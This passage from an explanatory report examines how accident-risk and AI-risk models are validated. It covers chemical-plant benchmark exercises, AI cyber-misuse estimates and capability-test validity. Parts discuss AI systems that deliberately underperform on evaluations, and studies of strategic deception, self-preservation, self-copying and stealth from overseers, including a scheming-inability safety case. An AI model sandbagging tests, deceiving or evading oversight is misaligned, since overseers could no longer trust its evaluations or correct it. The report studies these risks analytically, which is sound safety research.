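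The simulation in the sixth step repeatedly picks one expert at random, draws a value for every quantity from distributions fitted to that expert's answers, and calculates the harm. This keeps the experts' uncertainty in the result, and the uncertainty can change the estimate a good deal. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the mean of the distribution is

(a + 4m + b) / 6,

where m is the most likely value and a and b are the lowest and highest. If an expert thinks that 200 attackers is most likely but that there could be anything from 100 to 900, the mean is 300.

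Murray and colleagues warn that tests can underestimate a system's abilities, either because the testers did not try hard enough or because the system deliberately did badly. Every estimate that uses the scores would then be too low, in every scenario. Adding more scenarios would not help, just as adding alarms did not help at Buncefield, where the alarms shared a gauge.

### The route that nobody modelled

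Models of this kind normally include a "leak" term, the chance that the harm happens by a route the model leaves out. Murray and colleagues set this term to zero for simplicity, though they acknowledge that it is important and do not claim to have included every path to success.

The four-step example shows how this can change an estimate. Suppose another route to the same harm has a 0.05 chance of success. Without AI, the chance that at least one route succeeds is 1 − 0.97 × 0.95, or about 0.08. With AI, if the second route stays the same, it is 1 − 0.91 × 0.95, or about 0.14. The risk has risen by a factor of 1.7 rather than 3. If AI also raised the second route's chance of success from 0.05 to 0.2, the total would be about 0.27.

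| Routes included | Without AI | With AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-step route only | 0.03 | 0.09 | 3 times |
| Second route added, unaffected by AI | 0.08 | 0.14 | 1.7 times |
| Second route added, AI helps with it | 0.08 | 0.27 | 3.5 times |

Leaving out a route can therefore make the relative increase look either too large or too small. The absolute increase changes less, as long as AI doesn't affect the missing route. It is 0.06 in the first row and 0.057 in the second, before rounding. A company that only wants to know how much its system adds to the risk can accept some missing routes if it has good reason to think the system doesn't help with them.

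### Nine models of cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies SaferAI's method to nine scenarios, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Its two benchmarks are Cybench, which has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software vulnerabilities to find, exploit or repair.

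In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI systems of October 2025 increased the expected annual damage compared with a world without AI. The estimates rose further for an imaginary system that could do every task in both benchmarks. The increases came mainly from more attackers in some scenarios and from more successful or more damaging attacks in others, so a developer that looked only at success rates would have missed part of the effect.

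The sizes of the increases are much less certain than their direction. Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. SaferAI approached 43 experts and nine took part, and that scenario alone required up to 50 estimates from each expert per round. An AI system playing five different experts supplied the estimates for the other eight scenarios. In the ransomware scenario, which had both kinds of estimate, the human experts expected a much larger increase in risk than the AI system did, in places more than ten times as large.

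Amateur phishing showed the largest increase for the systems of October 2025, but the claim that the benchmark measures the relevant ability is one of the weakest for this threat. Phishing works by deceiving people, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they had no benchmark for this kind of social engineering. They used hacking scores instead and assumed that a system's other abilities would improve along with its hacking. AI quite plausibly helps people write convincing emails, but the hacking scores are hardly evidence that it does.

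In two scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies, the estimated risk fell. The AI estimator attributed this to the tools of the time hindering skilled attackers. But part of the fall may come from how the estimator expressed its uncertainty. It tended to give a narrower and more symmetrical range than the one for a world without AI, which by itself lowers the mean. In the earlier example, cutting the highest plausible number of attackers from 900 to 300 would reduce the mean from 300 to 200, even with the best guess still at 200.

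All nine models assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI system and that defenders don't adapt. Both assumptions raise the estimates, while the routes missing from the models may raise or lower them. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage. They hope the models will help experts find exactly where they disagree, which phrases such as "significant risk" don't do.

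### A network of causes

SaferAI represents each scenario as a simple Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each effect has a probability that depends on its causes. Jackson and colleagues compare this with an earlier proposal by Jackson and others that makes fuller use of such networks. The earlier proposal models the wider system, including defences, rather than following one kind of attack step by step. It estimates whether a threat has crossed a threshold at which a government or company should act. Murray, who worked on SaferAI's method, also took part in the comparison.

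The fuller network can include what SaferAI's models leave out, such as better defences that cancel some of the help from AI, but it requires many more estimates. An effect with three yes-or-no causes needs a probability for each of their 8 combinations, and one with ten needs 1,024. Standard Bayesian networks also can't contain loops, so they can't directly represent attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other. The bow-tie has the same weakness.

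Jackson and colleagues think that different questions need different models. A detailed scenario can show which step to defend, but a set of scenarios covers only part of the risk. Many experts at their workshop saw the total risk across such a set as a lower bound, which makes it a poor basis for declaring a system safe. Participants also favoured using several models together. If two models give different estimates of annual damage but rank the possible safeguards in the same order, a company can still decide which one to adopt first. This is good advice, but agreement between models is weaker evidence if they all leave out the same pathway to harm.

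### Perplexity, an indicator without a pathway

All of these methods require somebody to think of the pathway first. A recent proposal from OpenAI avoids this requirement. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate (The Next Web, "OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get", November 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick.

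To calculate perplexity, a tester gives the model a text and records the probability p that it assigned to each word that actually came next. The perplexity is

exp(−average of ln p).

A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in twenty would have a perplexity of 20. If it improved to one in ten, its perplexity would fall to 10, so a lower figure means a better model.

Such a measure is attractive because it is broad. Capabilities tend to rise together, so a general measure might register progress that increases risk through pathways nobody has thought of. Companies could also agree on it without first agreeing on which catastrophe to worry about. In terms of the four claims, perplexity could offer wide coverage, but there is very little support for the connection claim. No threat model implies that a harm becomes possible at a perplexity of 8 but not at 9, so any limit would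 be somewhat arbitrary.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier" (4 December 2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected a limit on perplexity to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for good results. Such training can make a model much better at tasks without making it better at predicting text.

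If Kaplan is right, a limit on perplexity would undermine the stability claim, because companies would stay within the limit while making their models more capable in other ways. The same perplexity figure would then correspond to a more dangerous system. Hopkins described the same problem with bonuses tied to safety indicators. The objection is just as convincing even though a company that favours reinforcement learning may have its own reasons to dislike the measure.

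Perplexity would be more useful as one of Leveson's signposts. A marked improvement could require a company to repeat its capability evaluations and look for new pathways. The threshold would still be arbitrary, but a bad choice would do less damage, since setting it too low would at worst cause an unnecessary round of tests.

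## How well have causal accident models held up when tested?

A quantitative risk assessment (QRA) estimates how likely an accident is by combining the probabilities of the events that lead to it, as in the petrol tank calculation. Rae, Alexander and McDermid (2014), in *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball*, say that the ideal test would be to carry out the same project many times, run each resulting plant for perhaps thirty years, and compare the accidents with the estimate. Nobody can do this, so researchers rely on a small number of partial checks. Goerlandt, Khakzad and Reniers (2017), in their review *Validity and validation of safety-related quantitative risk analysis*, observed that several industries use QRA widely but there is much less research on whether it is valid.

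### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

In a benchmark exercise, several teams analyse the same plant separately and compare their results. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre coordinated one with eleven teams between 1988 and 1990 (reported by Aniello Amendola and others). The teams disagreed widely, but the organisers could not analyse the reasons in enough detail, according to *ASSURANCE* (Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou, 2000). The ASSURANCE project, from 1998 to 2001, was a second attempt.

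This time seven teams analysed a plant that stored ammonia, a toxic gas, in one large refrigerated tank and ten smaller pressurised ones. Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002), in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*, explain that the teams received the same documents, visited the site once and could put questions to the staff, but used their own methods. Six of them estimated how often each of eleven accidents would happen. They later recalculated their estimates using the same pipe lengths, operating hours and numbers of deliveries. The results for five of the accidents were:

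| Accident | Lowest estimate (chance per year) | Highest estimate (chance per year) | Highest divided by lowest | The same ratio with shared inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 1 in 6.7 million | 1 in 270 | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Pipe from a pressurised tank breaks | 1 in 29 million | 1 in 4,300 | 6,800 | 44 |
| Ship's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 1 in 240,000 | 1 in 170 | 1,400 | 620 |
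| Truck's tank ruptures | 1 in 670 million | 1 in 4.3 million | 150 | 3,100 |
| Feed pipe has a major leak | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 4,800 | 42 | 26 |

Lauridsen and colleagues say that the shared inputs reduced the spread to one or two powers of ten for everything except the truck's unloading arm, but their own figures show less improvement. The ratio fell below 50 for six of the eleven accidents, but it was still above 200 for four and had grown for the truck's tank.

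Some of the disagreement came from the way the exercise worked. The teams counted anything from 6 to 200 metres of pipe from the pressurised tank. One team assumed that this pipe was in use for five hours a year, while the others assumed that it was always in use. Someone who worked at the plant could have quickly settled both points. But the teams also used different databases of equipment failures, sometimes took different figures from the same one, and disagreed about what could cause a failure.

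One team's estimate for the truck's unloading arm was far above the rest because the team considered four causes: the arm could break, the truck could move by accident, a flange could be defective, or someone could connect the flanges badly. General failure data existed only for the first cause, so the team guessed the other three, and those guesses made up most of its estimate. Without this team, the highest estimate would have been only 40 times the lowest. Lauridsen and colleagues call the high estimate exceptionally pessimistic, and it may have been. But a truck that moves while still connected is a real danger, and the other teams' estimates may have been closer together partly because their data left it out.

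The teams also disagreed about what would happen after a release. Some assumed that if the refrigerated tank ruptured, all the ammonia would escape into the air at once, and others that the tank's outer concrete wall would hold the liquid. Five teams produced maps that could be compared, showing the area where a resident would have at least a one in 100,000 chance per year of being killed by an accident at the plant. The average radius of this area ranged from 125 to 1,310 metres, so a council deciding where to allow new houses would have received very different advice from different teams.

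### Did the teams at least agree on the order?

A site can choose sensible indicators without knowing exact accident rates, as long as it knows which accidents are most likely. The teams were better at ranking accidents by likelihood than at estimating their rates. In the first round, all six teams that estimated frequencies ranked the rupture of a truck's tank last, and four ranked the ship's unloading arm first. They had also all identified the most important hazardous events, although the scenarios they selected differed greatly in detail. This gives some support to the coverage claim.

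Lauridsen and colleagues describe the agreement on ranking as good, but the rankings were sensitive to the inputs. When one team recalculated with the shared inputs, its estimate for the truck's tank rose more than 600-fold, which moved that accident from last place to fourth out of eleven.

The seventh team counted how many independent failures would have to coincide for each accident to happen, rather than estimating frequencies. By this count, the accident involving the truck's tank was among the most likely and the one involving the ship's unloading arm among the least likely, the reverse of what most of the other teams had concluded. This method mistakenly treats a weak barrier as equal to a strong one, as does judging a bow-tie by the number of barriers on each line.

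### What disagreement can prove

Rae and colleagues conclude from the European exercises that QRA is not accurate. They report that different teams' results often differed by more than a thousandfold, and sometimes by as much as a millionfold. An accurate method should give similar results whoever uses it, so large differences between competent teams show that the method is not accurate, even when there are no accidents to compare the results with.

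The size of a disagreement between estimates also sets a minimum for the error. If the highest estimate is R times the lowest, at least one of the two must be wrong by a factor of √R or more, whatever the true value is. For the truck's unloading arm, R was about 25,000, so at least one team was wrong by a factor of at least about 160.

However, agreement between teams can't confirm that an estimate is accurate. Two of the ASSURANCE teams gave the same failure frequency for the ship's unloading arm, 0.00048 a year, because both had assumed eight ships a year and 0.00006 failures per ship. Their agreement is no evidence that the assumed failure rate was right, since teams that rely on the same handbook share its errors.

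The accuracy an estimate needs depends on the decision. Rae and colleagues give the example of an NRC study that compared five reactors with a target for the risk of an early death, 5 in a million per reactor per year. The estimate for two reactors was 5 in ten million, so the conclusion would hold unless that estimate was more than ten times too low. Errors like those in the ASSURANCE project would be far too large for this purpose. The benchmark exercises covered chemical plants, though, and nuclear analysts may do better because they have detailed standards to follow. Rae and colleagues looked for studies that contradicted the exercises and found none.

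Analysts may also not know how uncertain their estimates are. Lauridsen and colleagues mention an earlier exercise on the reliability of technical systems, in which each team's error range was much narrower than the spread between the teams' estimates. Someone who read only one of the analyses would have been far too confident in it.

### Comparing estimates with experience

An estimate that is much too low can be refuted quickly. The battery of the Boeing 787, one of Leveson's examples of a badly wrong probability, was supposed to fail once in 10 million flight hours. It failed twice in the first 52,000. If the estimate had been right, the expected number of failures in that time would have been

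52,000 / 10,000,000 = 0.0052,

and the chance of two or more would have been about 0.0052² / 2, or one in 74,000. The observed rate was one failure every 26,000 hours, nearly 400 times the estimate. Two events are too few to establish the true rate, but they are enough to show that the estimate was wrong.

The absence of accidents is much weaker evidence. Suppose a QRA predicts one accident every million years at a plant that runs for forty years. If the prediction is right, the plant will almost certainly have no accident. But if the true rate is a thousand times higher, the chance of no accident in forty years is still 96 per cent, so an accident-free record hardly helps to show whether the prediction was right.

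The NRC gets more out of experience through its accident sequence precursor programme, which studies events that could have been the beginning of a serious accident, such as the loss of a safety system. For each event, analysts use a risk model to calculate the chance that the reactor core would have been damaged, given what had already gone wrong. Adding up these chances and dividing by the years of operation gives an estimate of how often core damage should occur. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 reactor-years include two events with a chance of 1 in 1,000 and twenty with a chance of 1 in 10,000. The estimate is

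(2 × 0.001 + 20 × 0.0001) / 1,000 = 0.000004 a year,

or once every 250,000 reactor-years. If the plants' own risk assessments had predicted core damage once in a million reactor-years, the difference would be a reason to look for failures that were more common than the analysts had assumed.

This tests the first part of the accident sequence, because the precursors happened and the NRC can count them. The rest of the sequence comes from the model. If the model omits a way for the remaining barriers to fail together, the programme will underestimate how close each event came to disaster. Rae and colleagues point out a related difficulty with the NRC's equipment reliability studies, which compare estimates with outcomes. The NRC uses those outcomes as inputs to larger risk calculations, so they aren't independent evidence that the calculations are accurate.

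Experience can also show what a model left out. In *Can Process Plant QRA Reduce Risk?*, Taylor (2016) reviewed 92 risk analyses over 36 years and followed up on what happened later. He linked 26 major accidents to incomplete hazard identification and to managers who did not act properly on identified hazards. More precise failure rates would not have prevented either problem. Taylor drew largely on his own professional experience, so he knew the cases in unusual detail but was partly judging his own work.

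### Small accidents with the same causes

Researchers can test part of a causal model on accidents that happen often enough to count. This works only if the common accidents share causes with the rare ones, and Hopkins denied that injuries and explosions have the same causes. In a 2015 paper on more than 23,000 accidents in the Netherlands, Bellamy found that minor and major accidents do share causes, but only within the same type of hazard.

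So minor falls can provide information about fatal falls, and small leaks about large ones, but falls provide little information about leaks. This qualifies Hopkins's position but doesn't contradict his main point about Texas City, where the spills had much more in common with the explosion than the injuries did.

Combining falls and leaks into one count can mislead. For example, a hypothetical site has 1,000 minor falls and 10 small leaks in one year, then 500 falls and 20 leaks in the next. The total drops from 1,010 to 520, which looks like a large improvement, but the leaks have doubled. Counting each hazard separately would reveal the increase.

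Bellamy's result is the best evidence that researchers can test the causes in a bow-tie on smaller accidents. It supports the connection claim for causes that minor and major accidents share, but it can't show that the model includes everything that turns a small accident into a large one. Researchers may learn a lot about corroded pipes and careless maintenance from a thousand small leaks, but if none of the leaks ignites, they learn little about whether the firewater pump will itself start a fire. The investigators' habits may also explain some of the similarity in causes, since people who look for the same causes in every accident tend to find them.

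### Texas City in hindsight

If no new accident is available, researchers can apply a model to an old one. Schmitz, Reniers and Swuste (2021), in *Predicting major hazard accidents by monitoring their barrier systems*, did this for the Texas City explosion, using a method developed for the fertiliser producer OCI Nitrogen, where Schmitz worked. They identified six barriers that should have kept the tower and the drum connected to it from overflowing. Normally each barrier would reduce the risk by a factor of ten and so earn one point, for a maximum of six. They then worked out how many points the barriers deserved as designed:

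- The level gauge got none, because it was unreliable when the tower was too full.
- The start-up procedure got one.
- The two high-level alarms got one between them, because both depended on the same operator's response.
- The high-pressure alarm got between zero and one, because the operator would have had to react quickly under stress.
- The alarm on the drum got none, because it would have left only about two minutes to prevent the release.

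The total was two or three points out of six. Schmitz and colleagues concluded that the company could undoubtedly have avoided the accident with adequate barrier management. They also matched dozens of organisational failings from the investigation reports, such as incomplete training and poor shift handovers, to the barriers.

The score of 33 to 50 per cent describes the unit's design rather than its condition on the day. It includes a point for the start-up procedure, which the operators did not follow, and a point for the level alarms, one of which was broken while the operator ignored the other. Without these, the score on the day would have been between zero and one points. The unit would have earned the same 33 to 50 per cent on earlier occasions when it started up without exploding. Managers could have learned from the score that the unit was badly protected, which would have been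 well worth knowing, but not that 23 March was more dangerous than any other start-up.

Schmitz and colleagues also calculated the score from the viewpoint of the operator on duty, who believed all six barriers were in order, and got 100 per cent. The difference between the two scores depended on knowing, for instance, that the gauge could mislead. The researchers had learned this from the investigation reports and a book by Hopkins, without visiting the refinery or speaking to anyone involved. Some people at the refinery may have known it too, but a study done in hindsight can't show whether they would have used it in the calculation.

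Researchers have similarly tested resilience-based indicators, which concern how well an organisation anticipates and copes with problems, retrospectively on the Deepwater Horizon and Buncefield accidents. Such tests can show that a method covers the causes of a known accident, and failing one would count heavily against it. But, as with Leveson's assumptions about TCAS, someone who knows the outcome can easily pick the relevant items out of a long list.

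### What a blinded test would need

A fairer test would give the analysts records up to a certain date from many sites, without telling them which sites went on to have an accident. The analysts would choose the indicators and their warning levels in advance, and someone else would compare the warnings with the outcomes. EPRI ran a similar test of STPA, but on only one real event at a nuclear plant.

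The sites without accidents are essential. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one site in 1,000 has a major accident in a given year. An indicator gives a warning at 90 per cent of the sites that are about to have an accident and at 30 per cent of the others. The chance of an accident at a site with a warning is then

(0.9 × 0.001) / (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.3 × 0.999) ≈ 0.003,

or three in 1,000. At a site without a warning it is about one in 7,000. This would be a very useful indicator, although 997 out of every 1,000 warnings would not be followed by an accident that year. But if it also gave a warning at 90 per cent of the safe sites, it would be worthless. The Texas City study can't distinguish these two cases, because it includes no other refinery.

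Explosions are too rare to test causal models of major accidents well. Gas leaks would be a more practical outcome to test against, at least in countries that have more of them than Norway, and Bellamy's findings suggest that the results would be relevant to larger releases. Such a test would still not cover what happens after a leak.

Thorsen started with the causes of gas leaks, checked whether the indicators already in use would have revealed them, and found that they would have missed several. This is more convincing than a successful retrospective test, because hindsight makes it easier to see a connection between an indicator and an accident. If an analyst who knows the cause still can't find an indicator for it, there probably isn't one. And because the indicators were already in use, nobody could adjust them to fit the leaks. The finding is evidence of poor coverage in practice, but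 it doesn't show that the indicators were wrong about the causes they did cover, or that a better model couldn't cover the missed causes.

### Three checks on a model of sand erosion

*Validation of Dynamic Risk Analysis Supporting Integrated Operations Across Systems* (2019) demonstrates three common checks on one method, the "risk barometer", which translates barrier measurements into a risk level that people can update often. The example is a pipe that carries oil and gas from seabed wells to a floating production vessel. Sand from the wells can erode the pipe.

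The researchers first checked the model against past accidents in databases and published reports. They found, among other things, a 2013 gas leak caused by sand production on the Norwegian installation Oseberg A, so the modelled pathway is real. However, their search terms, such as "corrosion", "erosion" and "sand oil", came from their own scenario. The search could therefore confirm a pathway already in the model but was unlikely to find one the model had missed.

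Next they compared the risk barometer with another method over 25 simulated years of operation. The two estimates mostly rose and fell together, which was to be expected because both methods used indicators based on the same simulated data. The researchers attributed the wave-like pattern in the results to the waves they had put into the simulation. The risk barometer gave more cautious estimates, but the comparison couldn't show whether either method was right.

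The third check was peer review, but the researchers acted as the reviewers themselves. They acknowledged giving every indicator the same weight because the oil company had provided limited feedback. An outside reviewer might also have asked about the filter that keeps sand out of the well's pipe. The model treats the filter as constant because operators can't adjust it, so wear on the filter would not itself raise the calculated risk. These weaknesses are forgivable because the paper aimed to illustrate how to do the checks, but they leave the risk barometer largely untested.

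Newer research has not changed the picture much. *The State of the Practice in Validation of Model-Based Safety Analysis* examined 151 articles published in *Safety Science* from 2010 to 2019. It found no relationship between how often researchers considered validation and the type of model, the industry or the country, though a sample of this size could miss small differences. *Accident Analysis Benchmarking Exercise* (Allford and Wood, 2021) reports another benchmark exercise by the Joint Research Centre, but it compared ways of analysing accidents that had already happened.

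### Can reviewers recognise a good analysis?

Defenders of QRA often blame its failures on poor analyses. Rae and colleagues accept that some analyses are much better than others, but argue that the better ones help only if people can identify them. They therefore developed a maturity model, which classifies the flaws that can undermine a risk assessment. An assessment reaches a level only if it has none of the flaws of the levels below.

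1. **Unrepeatable.** The report is too incomplete for a reader to work out what the analysts did. It may not state where the data came from, for example.
2. **Invalid.** The errors in the analysis are greater than the uncertainty it is meant to investigate. The analysts may have ignored human error or some of the causal pathways, or made false assumptions about how easily people would notice a problem.
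3. **Valid but inaccurate.** The flaws may distort the result but probably don't dominate it. An example is asking experts for their opinions without enough rigour.

At level four, most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the data and from the limits of scientific knowledge.

Several of the cases in earlier sections would not get past level two. The reasoning behind the CAST trial left out a pathway, and at Buncefield people made a false assumption about the switch. Rae and colleagues also count it as a flaw to assume that a system is safe as long as it behaves as designed, the mistake that led to the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. Another warning sign is a result that meets the official target exactly.

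The list is useful because a reviewer can check for most of these flaws without waiting for an accident. Rae and colleagues compiled it from published criticism, standards, reviews of real assessments and their own experience, and they call the model a hypothesis that still needs evaluation. Even an assessment with none of the flaws could be inaccurate, since careful analysts who document everything can still overlook a pathway, and the reviewer may overlook it too.

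Reviewers can also disagree with one another. *Benchmark Exercise in Quantitative Area Risk Assessment* (Fabbri, Jirsa and Contini, 2007) reports on a third European exercise, designed to examine how much they do. National teams from central and eastern Europe reviewed the same risk analysis of a Hungarian chemical plant, as a government inspector would. Rae and colleagues cite this exercise alongside the other two as evidence of large differences, but its design makes it mainly a test of reviewing. Reviewing matters because a regulator usually receives one analysis from the company, with no other to compare it to.

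### Are risk models useful even when their totals are wrong?

The usual defence of QRA is that people learn from doing it. Rae and colleagues describe a 2004 paper in which the nuclear engineer George Apostolakis defended QRA enthusiastically but chose not to defend its estimates of total risk. He argued that putting numbers on risks helps people decide which scenarios deserve attention, combine knowledge from different disciplines, communicate, and see where they need more information. An American Nuclear Society article likewise warns against a "numbers game" and says the emphasis should be on finding out what drives the risk and controlling it.

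The benchmark exercises don't refute this defence, because seven teams can calculate different risk totals and still all notice that the same pipe lacks a valve. Rae and colleagues suggest that it might be worth hiring several analysts with different backgrounds, because each could contribute something. They believe that QRA, done well, probably helps people design safer systems.

A causal model can be good enough for one use of risk indicators and not for another. An engineer who wants to know which barriers to test needs the pathways and a rough order of importance, and the benchmark teams did moderately well at both. The NRC's index for nuclear plants needs more accurate risk estimates, because if the risk model is wrong by a factor of ten, a system that should be yellow could appear white.

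Nobody has properly tested this defence, however. People who carry out QRAs say that the numbers help, but Rae and colleagues found no controlled comparison with a similar analysis without them. QRA is slow and expensive, so some benefit is not enough to justify it if the same money would have bought more safety elsewhere. Taylor concluded from his 92 analyses that QRA can reduce risk, though less than people might imagine, partly because companies failed to carry out the recommendations.

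A controlled comparison would be feasible. Several teams could analyse the same design with numbers and several others without, and independent engineers could judge the changes each team recommended, though judging them would be the hardest part. Rae and colleagues praise a proposal to count the distinct causal chains an analysis finds, but a count favours the longest list, as it did in some comparisons of STPA with older methods. The organisers could instead plant faults in the design and see which teams found them, which would at least let them score the teams against known answers.

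## How can the threat models behind AI evaluations be checked?

People who model the risk of an AI catastrophe can't check their models against records of past catastrophes, whereas insurers can check flood models against records of past floods. Jackson and colleagues note that nobody has documented possible near misses well either. Participants in their workshop of 22 experts suggested partial validation, which means checking one component of a model at a time. For example, researchers can test experimentally whether AI helps beginners with a particular task, even if they can't test every later step needed to cause harm.

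### Does the test measure the ability it names?

Evaluators usually report the share of questions an AI system gets right and treat it as the system's ability. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that this assumes a theory of what ability is. The usual one is classical test theory, in which a score is the true ability plus a random error. A longer test averages out random errors. But AI systems also make systematic errors, such as doing worse on questions in a certain format, and adding more questions in that format won't remove those. Suppose a system can solve 70 per cent of a certain kind of problem, but the test's format lowers its score by 15 points. A test with ten thousand questions will then give a very precise score of 55 per cent, and a developer that treats low scores as evidence of safety would be too confident that the system is safe.

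Item response theory, which many school and university entrance tests use, also takes account of how hard each question is:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × ability − b))),

where b is the difficulty of the question and a is how strongly the answer depends on ability. Let a be 1. A system that gets half the questions right when b is 0 has an ability of 0. A system that gets half of them right when b is 2 has an ability of 2, and would get 88 per cent on the easier test. The two systems have the same score but very different abilities.

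Jo and Wilson applied four theories of ability to seven open-source language models, using eight tasks from two benchmarks and several phrasings of each question. Classical test theory and item response theory mostly ranked the models in the same order. However, one model with the same accuracy on two tasks had a lower estimated ability on the task with easier questions. The other two theories divide ability into skills, and they gave different explanations for why the models did badly at tasks such as recommending films. Under one theory, the errors reflected poor social reasoning, but under the other, which treated knowledge of the world as a separate skill, more of them reflected missing knowledge.

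A system that scores low because it lacks knowledge may do much better once somebody connects it to a search engine, while one that reasons badly probably won't. The cause of a low score therefore matters for a threat model, because the same score could be lasting evidence of safety or could stop being so once the system has a simple tool.

A test can also measure something more general than its name suggests. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that when researchers use standard statistical methods to extract separate abilities from benchmark scores, the "abilities" often just reflect model size. The paper's proposed method accounts for size separately and better predicted scores on benchmarks that were not used to fit it. A developer could still use a biology score that mostly reflects size to tell that a new model is more capable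 overall, but the score would be much less useful for checking whether removing dangerous biology from the training data had worked.

### Marking the evidence on loss of control

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) assessed 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape human control, including strategic deception, self-preservation and the ability to copy itself to other computers. Three raters judged whether each study measured the property it claimed to measure, whether it covered all of that property, and whether the result was likely to hold in real use. They settled disagreements by majority vote.

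Criterion validity was left out because no accepted standard exists for any of these properties, just as psychologists in the 1950s had none for anxiety. The raters could therefore judge how well a study was designed, but not whether its result was correct.

No study got the top mark for how well it applies to real use. Uuk and colleagues classed six of the properties as "weakly plausible", which describes the strength and direction of the evidence, not a probability. They classed self-copying as "speculative", because the two studies of it pointed in opposite directions, and situational awareness (a system's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances) as "weakly implausible". These verdicts depend a good deal on how strict the raters are. Under stricter marking, five of the six weakly plausible properties would drop to speculative, and only strategic deception would stay weakly plausible.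 Under more lenient marking, situational awareness would become weakly plausible.

The AI systems in these studies date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the verdicts provide little evidence about current ones. The studies' limited realism is likely to remain a problem for longer. Uuk and colleagues point out that responsible researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous properties under realistic conditions.

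The study with the best marks came from Google DeepMind, which tested its models for situational awareness and for stealth, the ability to act without overseers noticing. The company used the results in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Uuk's raters had judged that the situational-awareness tests covered the property reasonably well, but Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) called them narrow in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They thought the results gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on these particular tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it would lack the abilities in real use.

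To judge how well test results support a claim, Barrett and colleagues asked how likely the results would be if the claim were true and if it were false. An invented example shows why the second likelihood matters. Suppose a developer initially thinks a system is equally likely to have or lack an ability, and a system without the ability fails the test 95 per cent of the time. If a system with the ability would fail only 5 per cent of the time, a failed test makes it 95 per cent likely that the ability is missing. But if a system with the ability would fail half the time, because the test is unlike real use or because the system does badly on purpose, a failed test makes it only about 66 per cent likely. Barrett and colleagues left such numbers out of their main assessment because the likelihoods are highly subjective and the tests overlap.

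### Do better scores make people more capable?

Even if a benchmark measures an AI system's ability accurately, people may not be able to use that ability. An uplift trial can test this part of the connection claim. Researchers randomly assign people to work on a task with or without an AI system, then compare how well the two groups do.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the largest and longest randomised trial so far of whether language models help novices with complex tasks in a real biology laboratory. The main outcome, which the researchers specified in advance, was completion of a series of tasks that together resemble reverse genetics, a set of techniques for making organisms with chosen genetic changes. Access to language models did not improve completion, but few people in either group finished the series, which makes the result less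 informative.

A trial is better at testing single steps than whole pathways. Suppose, for illustration, that three independent tasks each have a 0.4 chance of success, and that AI raises each chance to 0.5. The chance of completing all three almost doubles, from 0.064 to 0.125. But in a trial with 100 people in each group, only about 6 would finish all three without AI and 12 or 13 with it, and the trial would fail to find a statistically significant difference about two times in three. Counting every task separately would give about 120 successes without AI and 150 with it, and the trial would detect that difference about 70 per cent of the time.

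In exploratory analyses of the biology trial, language models made it easier for novices to start tasks, and novices who had them got further through the procedures, although no more of them finished in the time available. This matters for a threat model because someone with harmful intentions may have more time than a trial participant. The finding needs confirmation, since researchers who look at many outcomes will find some differences by chance.

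The trial also casts doubt on how evaluators often use benchmarks. They treat scores on the Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench as a sign of how much a system would help a novice, even though experts write the questions in technical language. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. The researchers think demonstrations may be better than text for teaching practical skills, such as keeping samples uncontaminated or judging by eye whether cells are healthy. They also suggest giving participants in future trials more training with language models. The gap between benchmark scores and human results may therefore shrink as people get better at using AI, even if the AI stays the same.

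*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a study of computer-based biology tasks. Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy worked on written and multiple-choice questions over two months. Another 47, who had studied science or technology and could program, worked on long coding tasks, typically one each. The tasks came from eight benchmarks, including the Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench.

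A study like this can show whether AI helps a novice answer benchmark questions, but not whether a novice who answers them well can do the work in a laboratory. Ten people is also a small sample, however many questions they answer, because one unusually capable participant affects hundreds of answers. Giving the same people both the benchmark questions and the laboratory tasks would be more useful, because researchers could see whether those who gained most on the questions also gained most in the laboratory.

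Similar trials exist in cybersecurity. Jackson and colleagues mention studies in which novice hackers get unrestricted access to an AI system and try to complete a challenge. They expect such trials to become more important because it is getting harder to find out how attackers would do without AI. Once most attackers use AI routinely, researchers will no longer be able to learn this from records of real attacks and will have to recruit people to work without it.

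Trial results also go out of date quickly. The biology trial tested models from mid-2025, and several generations of more capable models have come out since. A trial that found little uplift from the older models can't show that current ones provide little, but it is still useful for judging whether benchmark scores at the time were a good guide to uplift.

### Forecasting the result in advance

A modeller who already knows the result of a trial can easily adjust a threat model to fit it. Murray and colleagues would therefore like to use SaferAI's risk models to predict the size of the effect in cyber uplift trials, and to pre-register those predictions before the trials take place.

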